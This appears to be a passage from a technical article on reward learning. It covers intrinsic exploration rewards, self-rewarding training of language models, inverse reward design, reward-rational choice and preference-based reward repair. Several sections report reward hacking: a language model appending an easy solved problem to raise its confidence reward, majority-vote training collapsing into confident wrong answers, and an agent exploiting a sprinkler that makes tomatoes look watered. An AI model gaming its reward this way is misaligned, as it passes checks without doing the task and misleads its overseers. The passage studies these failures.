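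Novelty rewards favour states the agent has rarely visited. If $N(s)$ is the number of visits to a state, a common choice is $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, which pays 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, note that counting works well in small or discrete environments but often struggles in large or continuous ones. A set of joint angles, for example, hardly ever occurs twice. The agent can then measure the distance to past states instead:

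$$r = \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert s - s^{(j)}\rVert\Big)$$

where $s^{(1)}$ to $s^{(k)}$ are the $k$ most similar states it has already seen. If the three nearest are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres away, the reward is 0.18. If they are 4, 5 and 6 metres away, it is 1.79.

The third family rewards control over outcomes. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action can influence what happens next:

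$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In the middle of a grid, four moves lead to four different squares, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent where it is, so there are three outcomes, which gives 1.58 bits. In a pit the agent cannot leave, empowerment is 0. Computing empowerment exactly is intractable in large environments, so practical methods approximate it.

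Skill discovery applies the same idea to longer stretches of behaviour. DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need", gives the policy a randomly chosen skill number $z$ and trains a discriminator $q$ to guess that number from the state. The reward is

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of choosing the skill. With 100 equally likely skills, the agent earns 4.5 when the discriminator is 90% sure of the right one and 0 when it can only guess. However, the agent doesn't have to move to earn this reward. A hundred motionless poses are easy to tell apart.

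METRA rewards distance instead. It represents each state as a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, treats a skill as a direction $z$ in that space, and pays

$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s)\rVert \le 1$$

As in potential-based shaping, these rewards telescope, so the return depends only on the first and last states. An agent that holds a pose earns nothing, and since one step can change the representation by at most 1, a high return requires reaching states many steps away. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) compared DIAYN and METRA on a simulated four-legged "ant" with a hazardous area on the floor. The score was the number of safe squares the ant's skills visited minus the number of hazardous ones. DIAYN scored 4 and METRA scored 1,179.

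### The noisy television

Suppose a curious agent, rewarded for its prediction errors, explores a maze in which one room has a television showing random static. If each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is grey (0.5), and the error stays at 0.5 per pixel however long the agent watches. Its errors in predicting the corridors fall towards 0, so the television eventually becomes the most rewarding thing in the maze, although there is nothing left to learn from it.

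Rewarding disagreement between predictors avoids this problem in principle, because with enough data they all predict grey and so agree. Another remedy is to reward learning progress, the reduction in error, so that an error that stays at 0.5 earns no reward. But if chance makes the error 0.7 on one measurement and 0.3 on the next, the agent appears to have learned something. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found that an early version of learning progress gave such spurious rewards and could do worse than random movement.

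Random network distillation (RND) has the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network that takes the current observation as input. The same observation always gives the same output, so familiar observations stop being rewarding. Each new frame of television static is unfamiliar, however, so it can keep earning reward. In *Curiosity-Critic*, RND failed in much the same way as plain prediction error when its input included the television's pixels. When its input was only the agent's own state, it avoided this failure, and the world model ended with an error of 2.22, compared with 5.59 for visit counts. The agent still spent nearly half of its later training in the noisy half of the environment, because RND rewards novelty whether or not a place is worth learning about.

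Some methods resist noise only after a delay. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that AMA, a method designed to discount noise, needed about 400 steps before its reward for random changes disappeared. Until then, the reward could favour those changes. In a maze with a noisy room, Bastankhah and colleagues found that an RND agent spent two to four times as long in that room as their single-goal agent did. The noise lowered the success rate by only about 11% for RND and 8% for the single-goal agent, so in this case the noise mostly wasted time.

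Mohamed and colleagues build noise resistance into the representation. Their method, C-TeC, learns which future states tend to follow an action, as contrastive reinforcement learning does, but rewards the agent when the match is poor:

$$r = \lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(s_f) \rVert$$

where $s_f$ is a state from later in the same run. Static that changes independently at every step gives no clue about which future belongs to which action, so the representations learn to ignore it. Noise did not affect the method's performance in their television test. Exact empowerment also gains nothing from static, since the agent's actions do not influence it.

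### Twenty-four signals in one system

Most earlier studies compared a handful of intrinsic rewards and used different learning algorithms, which made it hard to tell which reward was best. In November 2026, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues put 24 intrinsic rewards into the same system in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. Nine were based on curiosity, four on novelty and eleven on control.

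Each agent learned a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's actions will change its situation. The intrinsic reward determined which experience the agent collected, and the world model learned from that experience. The researchers then trained a separate policy for each task inside the model, on imagined runs of 15 steps. They tested this policy before the agent had collected any experience while pursuing the task. A good score therefore meant the exploration had covered what the task required.

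Keller and colleagues first used 25 simulated control tasks in which the agent received body measurements instead of camera images. After a million steps of exploration, many of the methods matched an agent trained on the task reward. The other main test was Craftax, a survival game in which some achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, depend on earlier ones. After five million steps, the best method reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Many of the novelty and control methods that had beaten random exploration in the first tests did no better than random in Craftax. Keller and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the game's long chains of prerequisites, because exploration from images had worked well for a simulated walker.

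Curiosity was the strongest family. Methods were scored from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, averaged over six settings. The top four curiosity methods scored 83, compared with 65 for the top four novelty methods and 53 for the top four control methods. The researchers used the same results to choose the methods and the type of world model, so the exact scores are somewhat inflated. The comparison also put skill discovery at a disadvantage, because the task policies could not use the discovered skills and it measured only the value of the experience those skills had produced.

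Added complexity did not reliably help. The table shows how much exploration improved performance after some practice on the task, compared with starting from scratch. The gains are percentages of the task-trained agent's score, averaged over nine settings.

| Simpler method | Gain | More elaborate methods | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 17.7% | ICM; C-TeC | 12.8%; 0.8% |
| Disagreement | 19.8% | MAX; CIG | 18.0%; 10.7% |
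| RND | 20.1% | Never Give Up | 23.8% |
| Distance to past states (APT) | −1.7% | Proto-RL | 25.8% |

C-TeC resists noise, but that evidently did not make it the most useful method here. Proto-RL, a novelty method, had the largest gain in the table, so the best family did not always contain the best individual method.

Never Give Up computes a reward by multiplying two kinds of novelty, one relative to the current run and one relative to everything the agent has seen. After 500,000 steps of practice on Craftax, an agent that had explored with this reward scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The latter needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. Including its five million steps of exploration, however, the explorer used 5.5 million steps. If the saving carried over to other tasks, exploring first would take fewer total steps from the second task on, with 6 million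 steps for two tasks against 6.2 million.

In Craftax, raising the number of training updates inside the world model from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the policy's initial score but made it worse at learning from later practice. The model may predict familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a policy that trains in it for longer relies more on what the agent already knows.

### Skills on a four-legged robot

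Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, trained a policy with 100 skills for the Unitree A1 robot. They started from DIAYN. When the discriminator's input included the joints as well as the body's speed and tilt, the reward rose faster than in any other version, but most of the skills consisted of standing still in different positions.

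Their solution uses three discriminators that see different things: the body's speed and turning rate, its tilt, and its joints. The reward averages their results:

$$r = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\log q_i(z \mid o_i) - \log p(z)$$

where $o_i$ is what discriminator $i$ sees. Suppose a motionless pose identifies the skill perfectly by tilt and joints, but the speed discriminator can only guess among the 100 skills. The reward is then 3.1, compared with 4.6 if all three are certain, so the robot gains by moving in distinctive ways too.

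Cui and colleagues divided each measure of speed, turning and tilt into 50 intervals and measured the share that the skills visited. Skills trained with all three discriminators visited 58.7% of the intervals, compared with 49.6% for the best single discriminator and 22.2% for the one with access to everything. The skills also ran on the physical robot, with varied gaits and postures, but the researchers give no success rates for these trials.

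The agent discovered these skills without demonstrations or a task reward, but its designers still shaped what it learned. They included penalties for collisions, high torque and abrupt commands in the reward, much like those in a hand-written walking reward, and decided which measurements should make two skills count as different.

### The task still has to come from somewhere

An intrinsic reward can produce varied experience, a set of skills and a model of how the world responds, but it can't show which skills a person wants. Even the policies that Keller and colleagues tested without task-directed practice relied on a reward for each task. The system recorded those rewards during exploration and trained a predictor on them, but didn't let them influence what the agent explored.

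Agents that set their own goals still need some outside supervision. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds on goals they proposed themselves. One policy searches for goals that are hard for the agent, and a network predicts how often the agent would still fail after several attempts. Training then favours goals of intermediate difficulty. On new tasks, agents trained this way did better than agents that started from scratch or were pretrained with DIAYN. However, they still needed rewards to discover what each new task was, and Pappalardo had to decide what could count as a goal, such as a particular number of each object on the grid.

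An intrinsic reward sometimes leads to the desired behaviour without specifying it. A robot that has to reach distant places must learn to move, and a player who keeps finding new parts of a game often makes progress in it. But the same reward also favours dangerous new places. When Luan and colleagues marked every direction of travel except one as undesirable, METRA's skills visited so many undesirable squares that they scored −1,426.

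COLLIE corrects this with a few human-style labels. A labeller marks short segments of behaviour as bad, neutral or good. For any other state, the method finds the nearest labelled state of each kind in METRA's representation and computes a weight

$$w(s) = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}$$

where $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances to the nearest bad, neutral and good states. It then multiplies METRA's reward by this weight. If the distances are 3, 2 and 0.5, the weight is 1.70. If the bad and good distances are the other way round, it is 0.30, so the same movement earns less than a fifth as much.

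With 40 labelled segments of 20 steps each, the score in the directional test rose from −1,426 to 1,333, close to the 1,381 that hand-designed weights achieved. With only ten labels, it averaged 801 and varied a lot between runs. A simulated judge, not people, supplied these labels. Such labels only make some regions more attractive than others, and choosing a skill for a particular job still requires a task reward or a person.

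### Language models that grade themselves

A language model has already learned a great deal from human text, so its own opinion of an answer contains some information about whether the answer is right. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this to train models on questions without known answers:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. The program takes the most common final answer as the label.
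3. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The model trains on 32 of the answers with GRPO.

This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model trained on the test questions without their answers. In one experiment, a smaller model's majority votes improved as the model did, and the average accuracy of its single answers ended more than 20 points above what its majority votes had achieved at the start.

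The method can work even when many votes are wrong. Early in the AIME training, only 37% of the majority answers were right, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still correctly gets a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 8, and ten attempts contain four 5s, one 8 and five other wrong answers, all different. The vote picks 5, but the five other wrong answers correctly get 0, so half of the rewards are correct.

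That explanation is incomplete, because only the wrong answer gains in this example. Training must benefit from other questions on which the vote is right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) therefore examines whether the errors in the votes across a whole batch have a common component. The effects of wrong votes may largely cancel if the votes favour 5 on one question and 112 on another, but they add up if the votes all favour 0.

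Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced, does not compare final answers. It rewards the model's confidence in each token:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p_t\big)$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer, $p_t$ the model's probabilities for the next token and $U$ a uniform distribution over all tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities earn 0, while probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% earn 2.1. The table compares training signals for Qwen2.5-3B, which trained on mathematics problems.

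| Training signal | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Model's confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, rewarding answers chosen by voting worked nearly as well as rewarding known answers. Rewarding confidence worked slightly worse there but better on code, possibly because it encouraged the model to write out more of its reasoning.

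### When the model agrees with its own mistakes

Both signals reward the model for becoming more certain, whether or not its answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a simplified majority reward, training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1. This helps if the model initially gives the right answer 60% of the time, but if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, training drives the probability of the right answer to 0.

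He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that rewards based on voting and confidence all mainly sharpened the model's existing preferences, and that performance rose and then fell. All the methods eventually collapsed, at times that depended more on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness than on engineering choices. TTRL's ability to exceed its starting votes is consistent with this, since what a model learns from one question can change its majority answer to another.

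Training reward can look excellent during the collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model's self-assigned reward jumped just as its accuracy on other questions fell. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained by majority vote on science questions. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. It received the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

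Confidence rewards fail differently from majority voting. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that they concentrate the model's probabilities on very few tokens, which harms its performance on other tasks. After a collapse under majority voting, performance on code and general knowledge stayed about the same, because the model had mostly learned to put a wrong answer in the final box. The policy can also learn to exploit confidence rewards if the scorer stays fixed. When Zhao and colleagues scored confidence with the original model, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an easy, already solved problem to its answers. Scoring with the current model prevented this in their runs, but He and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't prevent eventual collapse.

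The number of training questions matters in a surprising way. Training was stable with up to 128 questions, whereas sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simple model in which each question has two possible answers and some parameters of its own. All the questions also share one parameter, which represents a general habit such as favouring a particular number. Each question's own parameters receive only a small share of the training, but the shared habit is reinforced by every question. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, which gives the habit more time to take over. The critical number of questions is roughly

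$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^{*}/F\right]}, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $\delta$ is the initial size of the shared bias, $\lambda$ is its influence on each question, and $p$ is the starting probability of each question's favourite answer. $F$ measures how strongly a vote among three samples reinforces that answer, and $F^{*}$ is its maximum, about 0.096, at $p = 0.79$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, a model that starts at 62% confidence collapses above about 220 questions. One that starts at 73% can train on about 2,000. Above 79%, small shared biases die out however many questions there are.

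Ding also trained a small neural network, and removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely. The theory correctly ranked training runs by risk but underestimated how often they collapsed, so developers can't yet use it to calculate a safe number of questions. It also doesn't show whether a particular vote is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) noted in November that the field still lacked a formal framework for when self-made labels are reliable.

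Developers can reduce the risk by training briefly on small sets of questions, as TTRL did with the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They can also add evidence from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from one round to the next, and how checking answers with a tool can overturn it. Early results from He et al. also showed sustained improvement without the usual collapse, using rewards that exploit tasks whose answers are easier to check than to produce.

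## Using several sources together

Many of the systems described so far, such as HIL-SERL, already combine signals. Designers usually add the signals together, using weights that they tune. Another approach is to treat every signal as evidence about the true objective and to look for objectives that would explain all of the evidence. Under this approach, even a hand-written reward is treated only as evidence of what its author wanted.

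### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly. The engineer expects dirt paths and grass lawns, and writes a reward for reaching the target while avoiding grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and may drive through it.

Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. Let $w^*$ be the weights of the true objective and $\tilde M$ that environment. The designer then writes a reward with weights $\tilde w$ with probability

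$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory the robot would follow in $\tilde M$ under the written reward, $\phi(\xi)$ counts what the robot encounters, such as squares of dirt and grass, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible objective, given the written reward.

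Suppose the written reward is 10 for the target, −1 for each square of dirt and −2 for each square of grass, with lava at 0 by default. A short route crosses three squares of dirt and two of lava, for a total of 7. A detour over eight squares of dirt totals 2, so a robot that takes the reward literally chooses the lava. But the engineer wrote the reward for an environment without lava, so a true lava weight of −10, 0 or 10 would explain it equally well. Under these weights, the short route would total −13, 7 or 27, while the detour would still total 2.

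Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot avoid the short route, because that route is still worth 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. The worst case depends on where the reward's zero point is set. Of the options they tried, setting it at the reward for the robot's average behaviour in the training environment worked best.

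In simulated maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. This held even when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings for each square and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when the reward used a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

The method also prevented a simple form of reward hacking. In the training maps, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain, and the written reward relied on the first. The test maps contained squares that registered as the target on only one sensor. A reward based on the other sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that registered on both.

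The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. A more basic limitation is that the written reward has to work in the environment it was written for. To approximate the calculation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the behaviour that the reward produces in that environment as a set of demonstrations. In CoastRunners, that would mean treating the boat's circling as a demonstration of what the designer wanted. In Booth and colleagues' study, more than half of the experts wrote rewards that failed in the game they were writing for.

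### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this reasoning to many other human signals. They model each signal as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people choose an option more often the better it fits their objective. Each option $c$ stands for some robot behaviour $\psi(c)$. If $r$ is the true reward and $C$ is the set of options, the person chooses $c^*$ with probability

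$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

When $\beta$ is 0 the person chooses at random, and when it is very large the person always chooses the best option. If an option could lead to several trajectories, $r$ is their average reward.

In a comparison, the options are the two clips, and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. In a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given the robot's arm, and each push represents the planned path bent in that direction. For a written reward, the options are all the rewards the designer might have written, and each represents the behaviour it would produce in the training environment. Switching a robot off also fits the formula, because the person chose to have it stay where it was rather than continue.

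As an invented example, suppose an arm carries cups across a desk. Its owner either cares only about speed or also wants the arm to keep away from a laptop. The two possibilities start out equally likely, and $\beta$ is 1. The arm receives three signals:

- The owner wrote a reward for speed after trying it on an empty desk. A reward that also protected the laptop would have produced the same behaviour there, so the owner was equally likely to write either one.
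- The owner prefers a long path around the laptop to a short one over it. The long path is worth −3 either way. The short path is worth −2 if only speed matters and −5 if the laptop matters too.
- The owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, but could have left it alone or pushed it closer. If only speed matters, these three options are worth −2.5, −2 and −2.5. If the laptop matters too, they are worth −2.5, −4 and −5.5.

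| Signal | Probability if only speed matters | Probability if the laptop matters too | Belief that the laptop matters, after this signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward for speed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choice of the long path | 27% | 88% | 77% |
| Push away from the laptop | 27% | 79% | 90% |

The probabilities of the separate signals multiply, provided that the signals are independent once the objective is known.

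Jeon, Milli and Dragan worked through a larger case in which a simulated arm had to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 possible sets of weights for these factors. A written reward that worked in two environments ruled out many of them, but some of the rest produced bad paths in two new environments. After one improved path and one comparison, every remaining set of weights gave the right path in all four. The person giving the feedback was hypothetical and made no mistakes.

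### When the model of the person is wrong

If the designer overestimates how reliable people are, the robot becomes too confident. In the laptop example with $\beta$ set to 5, the robot's belief that the laptop matters would rise from 50% to over 99% after the owner chose the long path, even if the owner had pressed the wrong button.

The designer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. In a comparison the person sees both options, but in a correction or a shutdown the designer has to guess what else the person considered. Someone who switches a robot off because the phone is ringing has no complaint about its behaviour, yet the formula treats the shutdown as evidence that carrying on would have been worse than stopping. Jeon, Milli and Dragan warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

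Multiplying the probabilities is risky too, because people's mistakes often have a common cause. A designer who didn't think of lava when writing the reward may also leave lava out of the clips that people compare. The comparisons then appear to confirm the reward without testing how it treats lava.

However, combining signals can help when they have different flaws. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a person watches short segments of an agent's behaviour and may replace one of its actions with a better one. The agent first learns to value these replacements above the alternatives, then trains on the written reward with a penalty for forgetting them. In Atari games and simulated highway driving, this worked better than learning from either signal alone. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the two signals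 usually being wrong in different situations, so that each can correct some of the other's errors.

### Repairing a written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed preference-based reward repair for written rewards that fail even in the environment they were written for. The designer supplies the reward and a reference policy. The method then repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy on the written reward plus a correction, which starts at zero.
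2. Record some runs of this policy and the same number of runs of the reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in every pair that contains one run from each policy.
4. Fit a new correction to all the answers so far, and return to step 1.

The correction $g$ is a neural network that adds an amount to the written reward $\hat r$ at each step. It learns by minimising

$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}}(\hat r + g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2$$

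where $g(\tau)$ is the discounted total correction along a run. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the corrected reward to agree with the answers. The second covers $D^+$, the pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly, and discourages any change to them. The third covers $D^-$, the pairs it ranked wrongly, and discourages changes to the better run.

In the merging example from Pan and colleagues' traffic task, the written reward gives 27.3 when a car stays parked on the ramp and 25 when it merges, but a person prefers merging. Either adding 5 to the merging run or subtracting 5 from the parked one would fix the ranking, but the third term favours the subtraction. This suits written rewards that score some bad behaviour too highly, as many do. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so enough comparisons can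 override the bias towards subtraction.

A small example shows why subtraction can be efficient. Suppose the written reward gives route A 10 points, B 8, C 3 and D 1, but B is really the best route and A the worst. The reference policy always takes C. Training first produces a policy that takes A, and the person prefers C. The correction lowers A's score below C's 3 points, so the next policy takes B after a single comparison. But if D were really the best route and B the second best, the method would still stop at B. The person would prefer B to C, which is how the written reward already ranks them, so nothing would lead the agent to try D.

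Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The conditions, which the experiments did not meet, include error-free answers that follow the regret model and comparisons that cover every run either policy could produce.

### What the repair experiments found

The experiments used the four reward-hacking tasks from Laidlaw and colleagues, with a harder layout for the tomato grid. A simulated judge that made some random errors compared the runs.

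| Task | Reference policy | Comparisons per round | Repair after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Cloned from a few simulated human drives | 361 | Level with learning a reward from comparisons alone |
| Tomato grid | Trained to water only some of the tomatoes | 361 | Ahead of every alternative |
| Diabetes | Cloned from a few runs of an insulin controller | 1,521 | Ahead of every alternative |
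| Pandemic | Cloned from real government strategies | 6,241 | Ahead of every alternative |

The alternatives included training on the written reward with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties for departing from the reference policy. They also included learning a new reward from comparisons, with or without such a penalty. Another was an earlier repair method by Chenyang Cao and others, which also learns an added correction but uses only the ordinary preference loss and compares runs of the current policy with one another. By the end of training, reward repair matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and it beat the reference policy in each. In repeated runs, it was significantly better than each alternative at some point in every task except traffic.

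The alternatives failed in different ways on the tomato grid. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch gave points for standing on any tomato square, so the agent stayed on one instead of watering the rest. The agent trained with Cao and others' method kept returning to a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered. The method compared only runs that went to the sprinkler, so it learned nothing about the tomatoes elsewhere. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the second and third terms from their method's loss, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent learned to copy that policy.

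Reward repair needs fewer comparisons than these alternatives, but two rounds of the pandemic task still take 12,482. At the three to five seconds per pair that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed, this is 10 to 17 hours of work, and a whole simulated pandemic takes longer to judge than a short clip. Fewer comparisons may be enough, since the 6,241 pairs in a round come from only 158 runs. If a person's answers were consistent, about a thousand comparisons would be enough to sort those runs from best to worst.

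A randomly initialised network worked about as well as the usual reference policy, because the method only needs behaviour that contrasts usefully with the trained policy's. This is an advantage over penalties for leaving a base policy, which need a good base policy. However, in every task except the tomato grid, the main experiments also started each round of training from the reference policy's network, which had learned from recordings.

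A sensible written reward matters more. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random network in the tomato grid, repair failed to reach near-optimal performance. Performance in that task also fell when they made the simulated judge noisier, so that its accuracy on a pair it had labelled correctly 90% of the time dropped to 75%. In the diabetes task, the repaired reward stopped working well when a new policy trained on it for much longer than the policies used during repair, evidently because the repair had removed only the exploits found by then.

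### Information per question

A designer who can ask for several kinds of feedback needs to know which is worth the effort. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare four kinds by how many possible rewards each rules out. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$. If a person prefers a trajectory with feature totals $\Phi^+$ to one with totals $\Phi^-$, the weights must satisfy

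$$w^{\top}(\Phi^+ - \Phi^-) \ge 0$$

Suppose the preferred route crosses six white squares and two grey ones, and the rejected route crosses four white and five grey. If the penalty for a white square is 1 point, the penalty for a grey one must be at least two thirds of a point.

A comparison gives one such constraint, while a demonstration gives many, because the demonstrated route must be at least as good as every other route from the same starting point. The table shows how much uncertainty about the weights remained in a small grid world.

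| Feedback | Constraints per query | Uncertainty after five queries | Uncertainty after unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Many | Lowest | Second highest |
| Comparison | One | Intermediate | Lowest |
| Correction | One | Intermediate | Second lowest |
| Emergency stop | One | Highest | Highest |

The order changes because demonstrations show only the best behaviour from each starting point. Comparisons can also rank two mediocre routes, or two routes with different starting points, which shows how bad different mistakes are.

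The choice of questions can matter more than the kind of feedback. In a second grid world with lava, emergency stops taught the agent more than randomly chosen comparisons. The simulated person pressed stop just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two random routes seldom differed in how much lava they touched. Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, as with the engineer whose map had no lava. They wrote an algorithm that first chooses informative maps and then informative questions within them. All four kinds of feedback led to almost no loss on new maps when the algorithm chose the questions, while the same number of randomly chosen questions left clear losses.

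Jeon, Milli and Dragan also found that demonstrations were the best choice at first and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Their simulated learner chose between the two at each of ten steps. It learned a more accurate reward than it could from demonstrations alone, and needed fewer steps than with comparisons alone. This supports the order that Ibarz and colleagues chose by hand for Atari games.

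Both studies assumed error-free answers and counted every query equally, which favours demonstrations. A comparison gives at most 1 bit of information, while a demonstration that singles out one of 1,000 routes can give about 10. But if a demonstration takes a minute and a comparison takes four seconds, a minute of comparisons can give up to 15 bits. Jeon, Milli and Dragan note that a robot could consider how long each type of query takes when it decides what to ask for.

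A designer who doesn't want to choose feedback by its average usefulness can use the rule in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), which selects the feedback whose least helpful answer would still reduce the possible error most. This rule would favor a question that is moderately useful whatever the answer over one that is very informative only if an unlikely answer comes back.

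### Cost and robustness

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including a walking humanoid. They trained a separate reward model on 10,000 examples of each kind. With error-free feedback, scores for groups of similar states and actions (called "descriptions") and comparisons between such groups generally gave the best results. Demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. In some environments, such as the swimmer and the four-legged "ant", agents performed well below those trained on the true reward.

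Equal numbers of examples don't necessarily take equal effort to provide. In this study, a program grouped states into clusters, and each "description" was the average true reward of one cluster. A person would struggle to score 10,000 clusters of joint angles, and might not recognise what the states in a cluster had in common. The demonstrations of humanoid walking came from an already trained policy, which a designer without recordings doesn't have.

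*MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns one reward from several kinds of feedback, uses different amounts of each kind. Its grid-world experiments use one demonstration for every 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. Its simulated moon landing uses 32 demonstrations and 256 of each of the other kinds. Such ratios imply a relative value for each kind of feedback, but the right ratio depends on how long people take to give each kind and how often they make mistakes.

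There is even less evidence on robustness. Metz and colleagues added errors to all six kinds of feedback and found that the reward models could still learn from it. However, they generated the errors by disturbing the true reward or the recorded states and actions. Real people get tired, react late and raise their standards as the agent improves, and these problems affect ratings and takeovers differently from comparisons. Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to find realistic error levels for each kind of feedback.

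Larian et al., Metz et al. and Jeon et al. all used simulated teachers, so their comparisons can't show which kind of feedback makes the best use of a person's time. The comparisons also leave out program checks and judgements by pretrained models, which mainly require engineering work and computation. Researchers could compare types of human feedback directly by giving people an hour each to teach the same simulated humanoid to walk. Some would compare clips, some would rate steps and some would press a stop button. A separate group would then judge the walks without knowing how each humanoid had learned.
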